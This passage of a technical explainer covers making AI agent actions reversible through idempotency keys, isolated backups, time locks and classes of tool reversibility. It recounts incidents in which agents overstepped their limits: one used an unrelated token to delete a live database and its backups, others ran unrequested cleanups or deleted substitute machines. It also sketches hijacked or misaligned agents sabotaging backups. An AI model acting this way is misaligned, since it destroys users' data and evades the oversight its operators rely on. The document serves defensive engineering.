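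### Cheaper ways to keep changes reversible

Many services offer simpler protection than a saga or a stack of recorded states. miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes putting a software layer between an agent and every service it uses. The layer would save outgoing emails as drafts instead of sending them, and move items to the trash instead of deleting them.

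Soft deletion marks an item as deleted and hides it but keeps its contents, so removing the mark restores it. Deleted Google Calendar events, for example, stay in the trash for 30 days. Soft deletion does not help when an agent overwrites an item instead of deleting it, unless the service also keeps old versions. Restoring an item also doesn't undo the effects of its absence. If a shop's agent soft-deletes a product for an afternoon, the shop loses that afternoon's sales of the product.

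With a waiting period, the service disables an item immediately but destroys it only after a set number of days. This is particularly useful for encryption keys, because destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. During the wait, any program that still needs the key fails, which alerts people to the mistake while they can still cancel the destruction. The delay gives no such warning if the key protects an archive that people open only once a year.

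Holding an action as a draft delays its effect until someone approves it. A person can discard a wrong email while it is still a draft, but sending the draft is as final as sending the email directly. Gmail's "undo send" gives the sender at most 30 seconds to cancel. Some drafts disclose information before anyone approves them, as when a guest reads a candidate's salary in a tentative calendar invitation.

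Holding an action can also confuse the agent. If it believes it has sent an email, it may write a follow-up that refers to a message the recipient has never received. Telling the agent that the email is waiting for approval avoids this, but the agent then has to plan for a possible rejection.

With a staged commit, the agent prepares a group of changes that take effect together after a check. A database branch works this way, as does reserving a hotel, flight and car before confirming any of them. A reservation may expire while the agent waits for a reviewer, and staging can't recover it. After the commit, any correction requires an ordinary undo or a compensating action.

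Versioned configuration keeps every earlier version of a system's settings, so an operator can reapply the last good one. This restores the settings but not the data the system held. If an agent removes a database from the configuration and the platform deletes it, reapplying the old version creates a new, empty database with the same name and configured size. The history also lacks any changes to settings that someone made by hand and didn't record.

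### Lost acknowledgements and idempotency keys

All these methods work better when the agent knows which of its actions took effect, but sometimes it can't tell. For example, an agent might ask a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 for a subscription. The service makes the charge, but the connection fails before its reply arrives, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement.

If a service's acknowledgement of a charge gets lost, the agent sees only a timeout, as it would if the request had never reached the service. Trying again may charge the customer twice, while giving up may leave the subscription unpaid. A saga has the same difficulty, because the timeout doesn't show whether there is a charge to refund. The acknowledgement of a refund can also get lost, and repeating the refund request may refund the customer twice.

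Some requests are harmless to repeat. Setting a price to $12 twice has the same effect as setting it once, so engineers call the operation idempotent. Charging a card is not idempotent by itself, but an idempotency key can make it so. The key is a label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeat:

1. The agent's software creates a key for the payment and saves it.
2. It sends the request with the key attached.
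3. The service makes the charge and stores the key together with the result.
4. If the reply gets lost, the software sends the request again with the same key.
5. The service finds the key in its records and returns the stored result without charging again.

This works only if the service and the agent's software both handle keys correctly. The service charges the customer again if it ignores keys, if it has deleted the key before the retry arrives, or if the agent's software creates a new key for every attempt. If the software uses one key for two different payments, the service may refuse the second or treat it as a repeat of the first.

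### UndoBench

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from lost acknowledgements. The main study used 12 workflows, including renewing a subscription, making a bank transfer and changing a database's structure. The agents ran on two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

Each trial consisted of two runs with the same settings, one without a fault and one in which a service made the requested change but its reply never arrived. There were 2,880 paired trials, covering every combination of 12 workflows, two models, two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, with 20 repetitions of each. The pairing makes it possible to tell whether an agent failed to recover from the fault or could not do the task even without one.

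Without a fault, the agents completed the task in 83.54% of trials. Among those trials, they also succeeded in 46.72% of the runs with a fault, a figure called the conditional recovery rate. A run counted as a success only if every required change happened exactly once, so an agent that finished its task but charged the customer twice failed.

| Recovery method | Conditional recovery | Trials with duplicate effects |
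|---|---|---|
| Naive retry: send the request again after any error | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Journal kept by the agent's software | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal barely helped because it recorded what the agent had sent, and the agent needed to know what the service had done. In this test, the journal method could not query the service and had no compensating actions.

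Idempotency keys did better than naive retry, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average hides large differences between services. Only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised keys, and in those the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. Three others were safe from duplicates anyway, for example because a database blocked the creation of the same table twice. In the remaining six, the services ignored the keys, and retrying caused duplicates in every trial of five workflows and in 45% of trials of the sixth.

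Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79.20% of tasks without a fault, but with naive retry their conditional recovery rates were only 21.08% and 21.89%. Gemini caused duplicates in 65.62% of naive-retry trials. When the researchers made every simulated service recognise keys, the two models recovered in 97.24% of cases with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses.

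The software in these tests calculated each key from the task, the tool and the details of the request, so two identical requests within a task had the same key. If a customer wanted two $50 gift cards and the agent ordered them separately, a service that recognised keys would deliver only one.

The best method also depends on when the fault occurs. On four workflows with several parts, the researchers compared faults before, during and after the change. They added a method that checks the state of the service before retrying. The table shows conditional recovery rates for the two commercial models:

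| Recovery method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, with the reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Journal kept by the agent's software | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Retrying is safe if nothing has changed. If the change finished, checking before retrying prevents many duplicates. A change that stops partway is the hardest case, because a key identifies a single request and can't repair a half-finished group of requests. Checking helped in only one of the four workflows, where the agent saw that a new version of a program was already running and only had to direct users to it. In another, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the recovery method couldn't remove it.

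These tests used simulated services and one fault per run. The 20 repetitions make the results for each workflow more reliable, but 12 workflows cover only a small sample of the services that agents use. A different set could give very different averages, depending on how many of its services recognised keys.

### When a restored agent repeats a payment

As in the school laptop example, an agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment may pay again, even if no reply was lost. An ordinary program restarted from the same point would normally send an identical request, and the bank could recognise the duplicate by its key. A language model writes the request again from scratch, and may generate a new reference number or change "May rent" to "Rent for May". If the key depends on those details, it changes too, and the bank treats the request as a new payment.

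Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier state could cause duplicate payments. They used Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. In ten trials, they restored the agent to a point just before a transfer, and the bank paid twice every time. It made no duplicate payments in ten runs without a restore. Making a model always choose its most likely next word does not reliably prevent duplicates, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

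The same study also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and found reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them. Users of CrewAI reported that it ran a whole task twice and sent emails again, and users of n8n reported repeated charges. LangGraph could run tools again when it resumed a task. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding a session doesn't undo effects outside it. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey relies largely on users' reports, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

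Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that frameworks often keep no record of which outside effects have already happened. Their study also suggests that, even leaving those effects aside, restoring the agent is often not enough. They used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

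Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and logs irreversible calls. A restore does not roll back this log. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. The model ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compares those that show what the agent intends, such as the recipient and the amount.

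If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply instead of sending the request again, and the agent continues as if it had just made the payment. If the call differs in an important way, such as by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The call can go ahead only as part of an explicitly new line of work, so that an agent doesn't take a different approach by accident after a restore.

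Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence when they published its design, so its accuracy and speed are unknown. The comparing model could mistake a repeat for a new payment or the reverse. If the bank's acknowledgement were lost, the log would have no reply to return, so the system would still have to ask the bank whether the payment went through or retry with the original key.

Even a complete log of calls may not show whether a request is a repeat. In the later paper with the school laptop example, Zheng and colleagues prove that a system also needs to know which calls refer to the same intended action. Two orders for the same laptop at the same price could be one purchase that the agent repeated after a restore, or two that the school wants. The software can tell these cases apart if it gives each intended purchase its own identifier before the first order and keeps that identifier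 through every restore.

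## Keeping recovery data where the agent cannot destroy it

Recovery data is useless if the action that destroys the original also destroys the copy. This has happened in some incidents, while in others people recovered nearly everything from a copy the agent could not reach. Most accounts are online posts by the people affected, so they show how recovery succeeds or fails but not how often.

### PocketOS

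On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for an API token (a code that lets a program give commands to a service), found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

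Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that nothing warned him it could also delete live data. He says every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, but that this token covered the whole account, and concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works but not which commands it allows, so a token limited to the database's project might still have been able to delete the database.

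Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest one he could still use was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site.

Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The old copy also no longer matched the records at outside services. The payment company Stripe was still billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

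Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Both sides confirm this in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), and say it took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. Neither side makes clear which copy Railway used. Until then, the recovery data existed, but PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself because only Railway's staff could restore from that data.

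### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and within a week three developers reported that it had deleted their data. Two of them lost files from their home folders, which hold most of a user's documents and settings.

In one case, a helper agent ran a delete command on investor Matt Shumer's entire home folder during a cleanup task. Shumer stopped the command partway, but it had already removed most of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026). In the other, the agent finished Joey Kudish's task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested and passed a wrong folder name to a helper agent. Kudish recovered from backups, according to Ticong's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (2026).

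The third developer, Bruno Lemos, asked for sample data for testing on his own computer. The agent ran the project's tests, which end by emptying the database they use. The project's settings pointed the tests at the live database, so the cleanup emptied live tables. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026) gives no figure for how much Lemos recovered. The database was on Neon, so he may have been able to recover the data for as long as Neon kept the relevant part of its log.

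OpenAI confirmed the file deletions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, described "a handful of reports", most often from users who had given the coding agent full access and turned off its sandbox and the automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to change the home folder's location setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. This explains Shumer's loss but not Lemos's, which came from a wrong address. In August, OpenAI updated Codex to check the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

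OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before the release. Ticong cites a case from the company's safety documentation in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped their running programs and deleted workspaces that may have held unsaved work.

An unconfirmed post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, describes a loss where there was no second copy. The writer tried to recover the files from the disk, but 95% were at least partly overwritten. Deleting a file normally just marks its blocks as free, so recovery software can find the contents until the computer reuses them. Many solid-state drives also erase freed blocks by themselves. People who discover a deletion should therefore stop using the disk at once, but they may still recover nothing.

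On 28 July, a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal project. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Prisma works out what has changed by emptying and rebuilding a disposable "shadow database". The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which relies on the developer's account alone. Two days after the incident, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced that Prisma's next version would have no shadow database and no reset command.

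### A project and its history

In September 2026, a developer using Claude Code on Windows reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Many outlets repeated the story, but Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much the developer lost.

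The developer had told the agent to test its repairs in a "mirror", a copy of the project, and to leave the working files alone. To rebuild the mirror, the agent wrote a script that deleted the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted files there. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

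The developer used Git, but the script also damaged the Git history, which was in a folder inside the project. Git's index, which lists the project's files, survived. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that Git could therefore still show thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on another server. Claude Code's own checkpoints would not have helped because they do not cover files that a script deletes.

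### Files that came back from cloud storage

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and the agent deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his entire current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026) reports that the files were recovered through the storage service Dropbox.

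Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had a similar escape when an agent that was renaming folders deleted 15 years of family photographs. The agent used the command line, so the files never went to the computer's trash. Apple's backup program and ordinary recovery tools could not restore them. Apple's support staff then showed him how to restore files deleted from iCloud Drive in the last 30 days, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

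Both recoveries depended on the provider keeping deleted files. Services like Dropbox and iCloud Drive synchronise folders, so when an agent deletes a file on one computer, the service removes it from the others as well. The file can then be recovered only from the provider's servers, and only until the copy there expires.

Lost files can sometimes be recovered from records that nobody intended as a backup. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a case in which the backup proved useless, but Claude Code had logged the text of files as it read and wrote them. An agent rebuilt most of the files from those logs in a few hours, but not the project's Git history.

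### One credential for the data and its backups

In the PocketOS case, one token could delete both the database and the backups. In the September case, the agent needed no token, because the user account it ran under could write to the project, its mirror and its Git history. Putting a backup in another folder or on another disk does not protect it from an agent that has permission to delete it. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) warns that an agent can delete a database and its backups faster than anyone can step in.

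The most direct remedy is to keep backups in a separate account, which works like this:

1. The operator opens a second account that holds only backups.
2. A program in that account regularly connects to the live system, with permission to read but not to change anything, and copies the data.
3. No machine where the agent works holds a credential for the backup account.
4. If the live data is lost, a person logs in to the backup account and starts the restore.

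Backups are safer from an agent when the backup account fetches the data from the live system, because the only credential used for copying then belongs to the backup side. If the live system sent its own backups, it would need a credential for the backup account, and an agent might find it, as Cursor found the domain token.

Two accounts can still share a weak point. An administrator's laptop may be logged in to both, or one email address may be able to reset both passwords. If the backups are encrypted, the key needs separate protection too.

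The agent should not run the backups. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it.

Keeping backups in a separate account with the same cloud provider does not protect them from the provider's own mistakes. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund. The fund had copies in more than one region, but the deletion affected those too. A backup with another provider saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

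### Append-only storage and time locks

Sometimes the live system has to send its own backups, for instance because a company's network blocks incoming connections. Append-only storage makes this safer by letting the sender add new copies but not change or delete old ones.

Suppose a program saves a backup every night under the name "latest", and an agent empties the database on Tuesday afternoon. On ordinary storage, Tuesday night's empty backup replaces Monday's, which was the last good copy. On append-only storage, the service keeps both as separate versions, so the operator can restore Monday's. A delete command may hide the file, but the old versions remain.

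Old backups must eventually be deleted, or storage would grow without limit. The service should delete them based on age rather than number. If it keeps only the last 30 backups, a faulty program that saves one every minute would displace every good backup within half an hour. If it keeps every backup for 30 days, the same fault wastes space but doesn't cause any to be deleted early.

An administrator can change the rules of append-only storage, and an agent with the administrator's login could too. A time lock prevents this by attaching a date to each stored copy. The service refuses every request to delete or overwrite the copy before that date, whoever sends it, and an administrator can move the date later but not earlier. Some services also offer a weaker lock that users with special permission can remove. This is useful for correcting mistakes, but it doesn't protect against an agent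 that has that permission.

The service must also prevent administrators from changing its clock. On a self-hosted server, an administrator could set the date forward and end every lock at once. Customers of a large storage provider cannot change the clock, but closing the whole account may still remove the data.

If nobody can open the lock on a backup, the operator can't delete the backup before the lock ends, even if a customer asks the operator to delete their records and the backup contains them. The operator also has to pay for every locked copy until its lock ends.

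### Delayed deletion and offline copies

A delay before permanent deletion would have prevented most of the harm to PocketOS. Railway kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but only when they were deleted through its website. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

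A deletion delay has to apply to every way of deleting the data. A computer's trash, for example, does not, because command-line deletions skip it. Building the delay into the storage service avoids this problem.

The delay must also be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. Crane's agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane discovered the loss immediately, but staff at an office that closes for the weekend wouldn't have found out until Monday, after the delay had ended. It helps to send the owner a message when the delay begins, provided the agent can't delete it.

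No command can change or delete an offline copy, such as a disk in a drawer. It protects against stolen passwords, faulty permissions and mistakes by a cloud provider. Its disadvantages are that connecting it takes work and that it contains nothing newer than the last time someone did so.

A backup disk is vulnerable while it is connected, because an agent that deletes everything it can reach would also delete the files on that disk. Alternating between two disks solves this, because one is always disconnected. After an incident, people should connect the disk only to a computer on which the agent can't run.

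### Restore drills

A backup program can appear to work every night while producing incomplete or unusable backups. It may omit a folder that someone added later, save a database in a format the current software can't read, or send its error messages to an address nobody checks.

In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, ran a delete command on the live copy of a database, mistaking it for the secondary copy. The engineer stopped the command two seconds later, but about 300 GB was already gone. The team then found that none of its five backup methods had worked as planned, as Voss recounts in *The Backup That Wasn't*.

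A restore drill finds such problems while the original data still exists. Someone restores the backup to a separate system and starts the software that uses it. Comparing the number of records with the live system can expose missing data, and opening a sample of files can show whether they are readable. The restored system should have no access to outside services, because it might otherwise resend old emails or charge customers twice.

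The drill should begin with a specific loss and use only what would survive it. PocketOS could have started with the deletion of its live volume. Anyone who had read Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups would then have had to look for another copy and would have found only an old one. A drill that restored a backup while the volume still existed would have appeared to work.

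Drills also test whether anyone still has the access needed to restore the data, and how long restoring it takes. The person in charge may discover that the only colleague with the backup password has left, or that copying the data back takes three days.

### When the agent is hijacked or misaligned

The agents in these incidents appear to have been careless, and none of the accounts suggests that an agent deliberately prevented recovery. But a hijacked or misaligned agent might. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as a web page. A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Either might find and destroy the backups before touching the live data, or wait for the good copies to expire.

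Written rules have already failed against careless agents, so they can't be relied on against hostile ones. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's agent ignored a code freeze (a ban on changes to the system) in the 2025 case where Jason Lemkin got his database back. Safeguards on the agent's own machine can fail too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion that happened while the developer was testing such safeguards.

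The PocketOS agent also went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Operators should therefore assume that an agent can use any password or token stored on its machine. Under that assumption, snapshots in the agent's working folder and files in the trash offer no protection from a hostile agent. Other protections hold only under certain conditions:

| Protection | Condition for holding against a hostile agent |
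|---|---|
| Separate backup account | No machine the agent can control gives access to it |
| Append-only storage | The agent can't get the administrator's login |
| Time lock | Nobody can shorten it, and someone finds the damage before it ends |
| Delayed deletion | The agent can't end the delay early, and a person gets a warning |
| Offline copy | Nobody connects it to a machine the agent controls |

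Time locks and offline copies are the strongest of these because they do not depend on keeping a password secret. But they protect only copies that already exist. A hostile agent on the live system could stop the backup program or give it false data to save. The backup account should raise an alarm if a new copy doesn't arrive. Restore drills should run on a machine the agent can't reach, so that the agent can't falsify the result.

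Before restoring anything, the operator should stop the agent and revoke its credentials, or the agent may delete the restored data. If malicious text hijacked the agent, the restored files may also contain that text, and someone should find and remove it before an agent reads those files again.

None of these measures prevents a hostile agent from copying secrets and sending them elsewhere. Backups add to this risk because each one is another copy of the secrets. Keeping backups in an account the agent can't read protects them from theft as well as deletion.

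### Damage that spreads into every backup

A deletion is usually obvious, but an agent can also change data in ways that nobody notices for weeks. Every backup made in that time contains the damage, while the older, clean copies expire.

Suppose a company keeps nightly copies of its accounts for 30 days. On 1 March, an agent that tidies the accounts starts rounding some invoice amounts incorrectly, and a customer complains on 10 April. By then the oldest copy dates from mid-March, so all 30 contain wrong amounts. If the company had discovered the error after ten days, it would still have had about 20 clean copies. In general, if a company keeps daily copies for R days and discovers the damage after n days, about R − n clean copies remain, and none remain once n reaches R.

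Locks and offline storage do not help if the data was already damaged when it was backed up. The usual backup checks do not detect this damage either, because they compare checksums of the original and the copy, which match when the copy reproduces the original, errors included.

If the company also kept the last copy of each month for a year, it would still have the correct amounts from the end of February. This takes more storage, but far less than keeping every nightly copy for a year. As with point-in-time recovery, the company should copy back only the affected amounts, so that it doesn't lose about six weeks of later work. If the agent rounded some newer invoices before they were first backed up, no backup has the correct amounts, and the company would need another source, such as the customers' copies of the invoices.

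Finding the damage sooner keeps more clean copies available. *Claude Code ate my repo* describes a system that automatically saved an agent's changes to Git. After Git's index became corrupted, the system recorded 875 of the project's 876 files as deleted. A language model described the change as the removal of "archived logs and obsolete project files", so anyone skimming the history would have taken it for routine tidying.

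Counting the missing files would have caught that mistake, since a tidy-up rarely deletes 99.9% of a project. A program in the backup account can compare each new copy with the previous one and alert a person when too many files have disappeared or changed. For files that should never change, such as old photographs or signed contracts, even one difference is a reason to investigate.

Small errors in data that changes every day are the hardest to find, because the backup program can't distinguish a wrong invoice from a corrected one. Comparing totals with records that the agent can't edit, such as bank statements, can reveal some of them. If the totals don't match, the operator should stop automatically deleting old backups until someone has found the cause. Otherwise, the last clean copy may be deleted during the investigation.

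## Telling in advance which tool calls can be undone

A nightly backup can't restore a file that an agent creates in the morning and destroys in the afternoon. To protect recent work, a system has to save the current state just before the agent changes it, so it needs to judge each tool call before running it. If the call changes nothing or is easy to reverse, the system can let it run. If the call would destroy something that a copy could restore, the system should save a copy first. If no copy would help, as with an email to a customer, the system should ask a person first.

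Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio for a whole task, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts. The ratio may help someone decide which tools to give an agent, but it isn't enough to decide what to do about a particular call.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the agent, called the host, passes on the agent's calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the standard's specification, includes an example tool called `execute_sql`. The agent supplies two arguments, a region and a database query, and the query determines what the tool does:

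| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM customers` | Reads the customers' names |
| `UPDATE customers SET discount = 0` | Overwrites every customer's discount |
| `DROP TABLE customers` | Deletes the whole table |

Checking the first word of a database query doesn't reliably show whether the query changes data, because one that starts with `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows. Tools that seem only to read can also have an option that writes. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, an AI-assisted review recommended rating `browser_find` as having no effect because it had missed an option for naming an output file.

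Whether a tool call can be undone can also depend on circumstances that the call doesn't show. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the browser tab and used the browser's command to reopen it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari reopened the page with the box empty. All three lost an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor. The browsers ran under different conditions, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the same call to close a tab could destroy a draft or leave it recoverable.

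### Safety hints in the Model Context Protocol

An MCP server can attach four safety hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types* defines them and gives the value that a host should assume if a hint is missing:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
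| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside people or systems | True |

A host that follows these defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. But none of the hints indicate whether a call can be undone, what undoing it would require or how long the recovery data will last. The destructive hint is a poor substitute for this information. Publishing a message only adds something, so a server could accurately mark the tool as non-destructive even though nobody can undo the message's effect on people who have read it.

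Each hint applies to a whole tool, so `execute_sql` has the same hints whether the query reads a name or drops a table. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) lists hints that change between calls as an open question. It also lists a draft proposal for checks before a call runs.

A server can also give false hints, for example by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. The specification therefore requires hosts to distrust hints from servers they don't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, recommends firmer controls, such as sandboxes, wherever safety has to be guaranteed.

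Many servers give no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the protocol's official list and got 195 of them to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints. Servers labelled either all their tools or none.

Most hosts ignore the destructive hint. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, and seven asked for approval whether or not the server had marked the tool as destructive. Only Codex used the hints to decide, and Qwen Code left the decision to a language model. The researchers also paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application would have run the tool without a person's approval.

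If every application asked the user before using any tool that its server hadn't marked as read-only or non-destructive, that figure would fall to 5.4%, but users would be interrupted much more often. Among tools that had looked risky but turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs that require the user's approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system rates how reversible a tool is by the least reversible kind of effect the tool has permission to cause, rather than relying on the tool's own description. A tool can be declared harder to undo than this rating, but the system won't start if any tool is declared easier to undo. The system also saves a file's old contents before a file tool overwrites them.

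### The five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing to undo | Viewing the changes waiting for the next Git commit | Act |
| R1: restorable | Meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2: compensable | A known action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
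| R3: hard to recover | Needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes waiting for the next Git commit | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can restore or compensate for the effect | Running a query that writes to a database | Never act without explicit permission |

Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave a small trace in the database. Unstaging changes in Git is R3 because staging the file again doesn't always restore them. If a user staged one version of a file and then kept editing it, staging the file again adds the newer version. R3 also covers changes to access rights and passwords.

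A program called a classifier assigns each call a class. It starts with the tool's class in a registry, which is based on the broadest effect the tool can have. It then applies the first rule that matches the call's arguments. For example, a file-editing tool may have a preview mode that shows a change without making it, and a rule can lower such calls to R0. If no rule matches, the call keeps the tool's registry class.

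A rule that lowers a call's class should describe a narrow form of call known to be safe, because a rule that only looked for dangerous words such as `DROP` would miss a call to a stored function that deletes rows.

If the registry doesn't list a tool, the classifier can use hints from a trusted server. Without hints, it treats the call as R4, so the tool needs permission until someone has examined it.

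Saving the prior state can lower a call's class to R1. Suppose an agent is about to overwrite a private spreadsheet. The operator has declared that the system will copy the file first, and has specified how to restore the copy and how long to keep it. Once the system confirms that the copy exists, the call counts as R1 and the agent can continue. If the copy fails, for example because the disk is full, the call keeps its original class and the system refers it to a person. The copy cannot lower the class of a payment, a disclosure or a change to any other file.

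The classifier checks only that someone has declared and confirmed the copy. It doesn't make the copy or test whether it is complete, so the R1 label is only as reliable as the backup system.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They drafted the labels with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rating 148 of them:

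| Class in the registry | Tools | Share | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that can change something, the registry rates 115, or 57%, as irreversible.

The reviewer agreed with the registry on 75 of the 148 tools, chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. Disagreement was common among the R1 and R2 tools, all of which were in the sample. If each class's rate of agreement held across the registry, about 74% of all labels would match. But the disagreement over R1 matters most, because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. The reviewer moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class.

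Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it. The review is also weak evidence that the matching labels are correct, because Sufi helped write the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches.

The researchers also converted the servers' own safety hints into classes and compared them with the registry. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 got a different class, which was higher than the registry's for 85 and lower for 33. Some differences were unavoidable because no combination of hints corresponds to R2. More seriously, ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry were R0 according to their hints.

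For 61 tools, the difference between the hints and the registry's labels would change whether the system requires approval. Following the hints would remove the requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41. The comparison can't show which source is right, because the registry's labels are drafts, but it does show how often the two disagree.

### Replaying recorded runs

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The recordings came from AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in material that agents read, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers counted the recorded calls for which the system would have asked for approval, which they call approval points, but did not run the agent again.

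The classes were compared with a simple read/write rule that requires confirmation before every change. Once an agent had read any data in a session, the class-based system also treated every later call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

| | Class-based system | Read/write rule |
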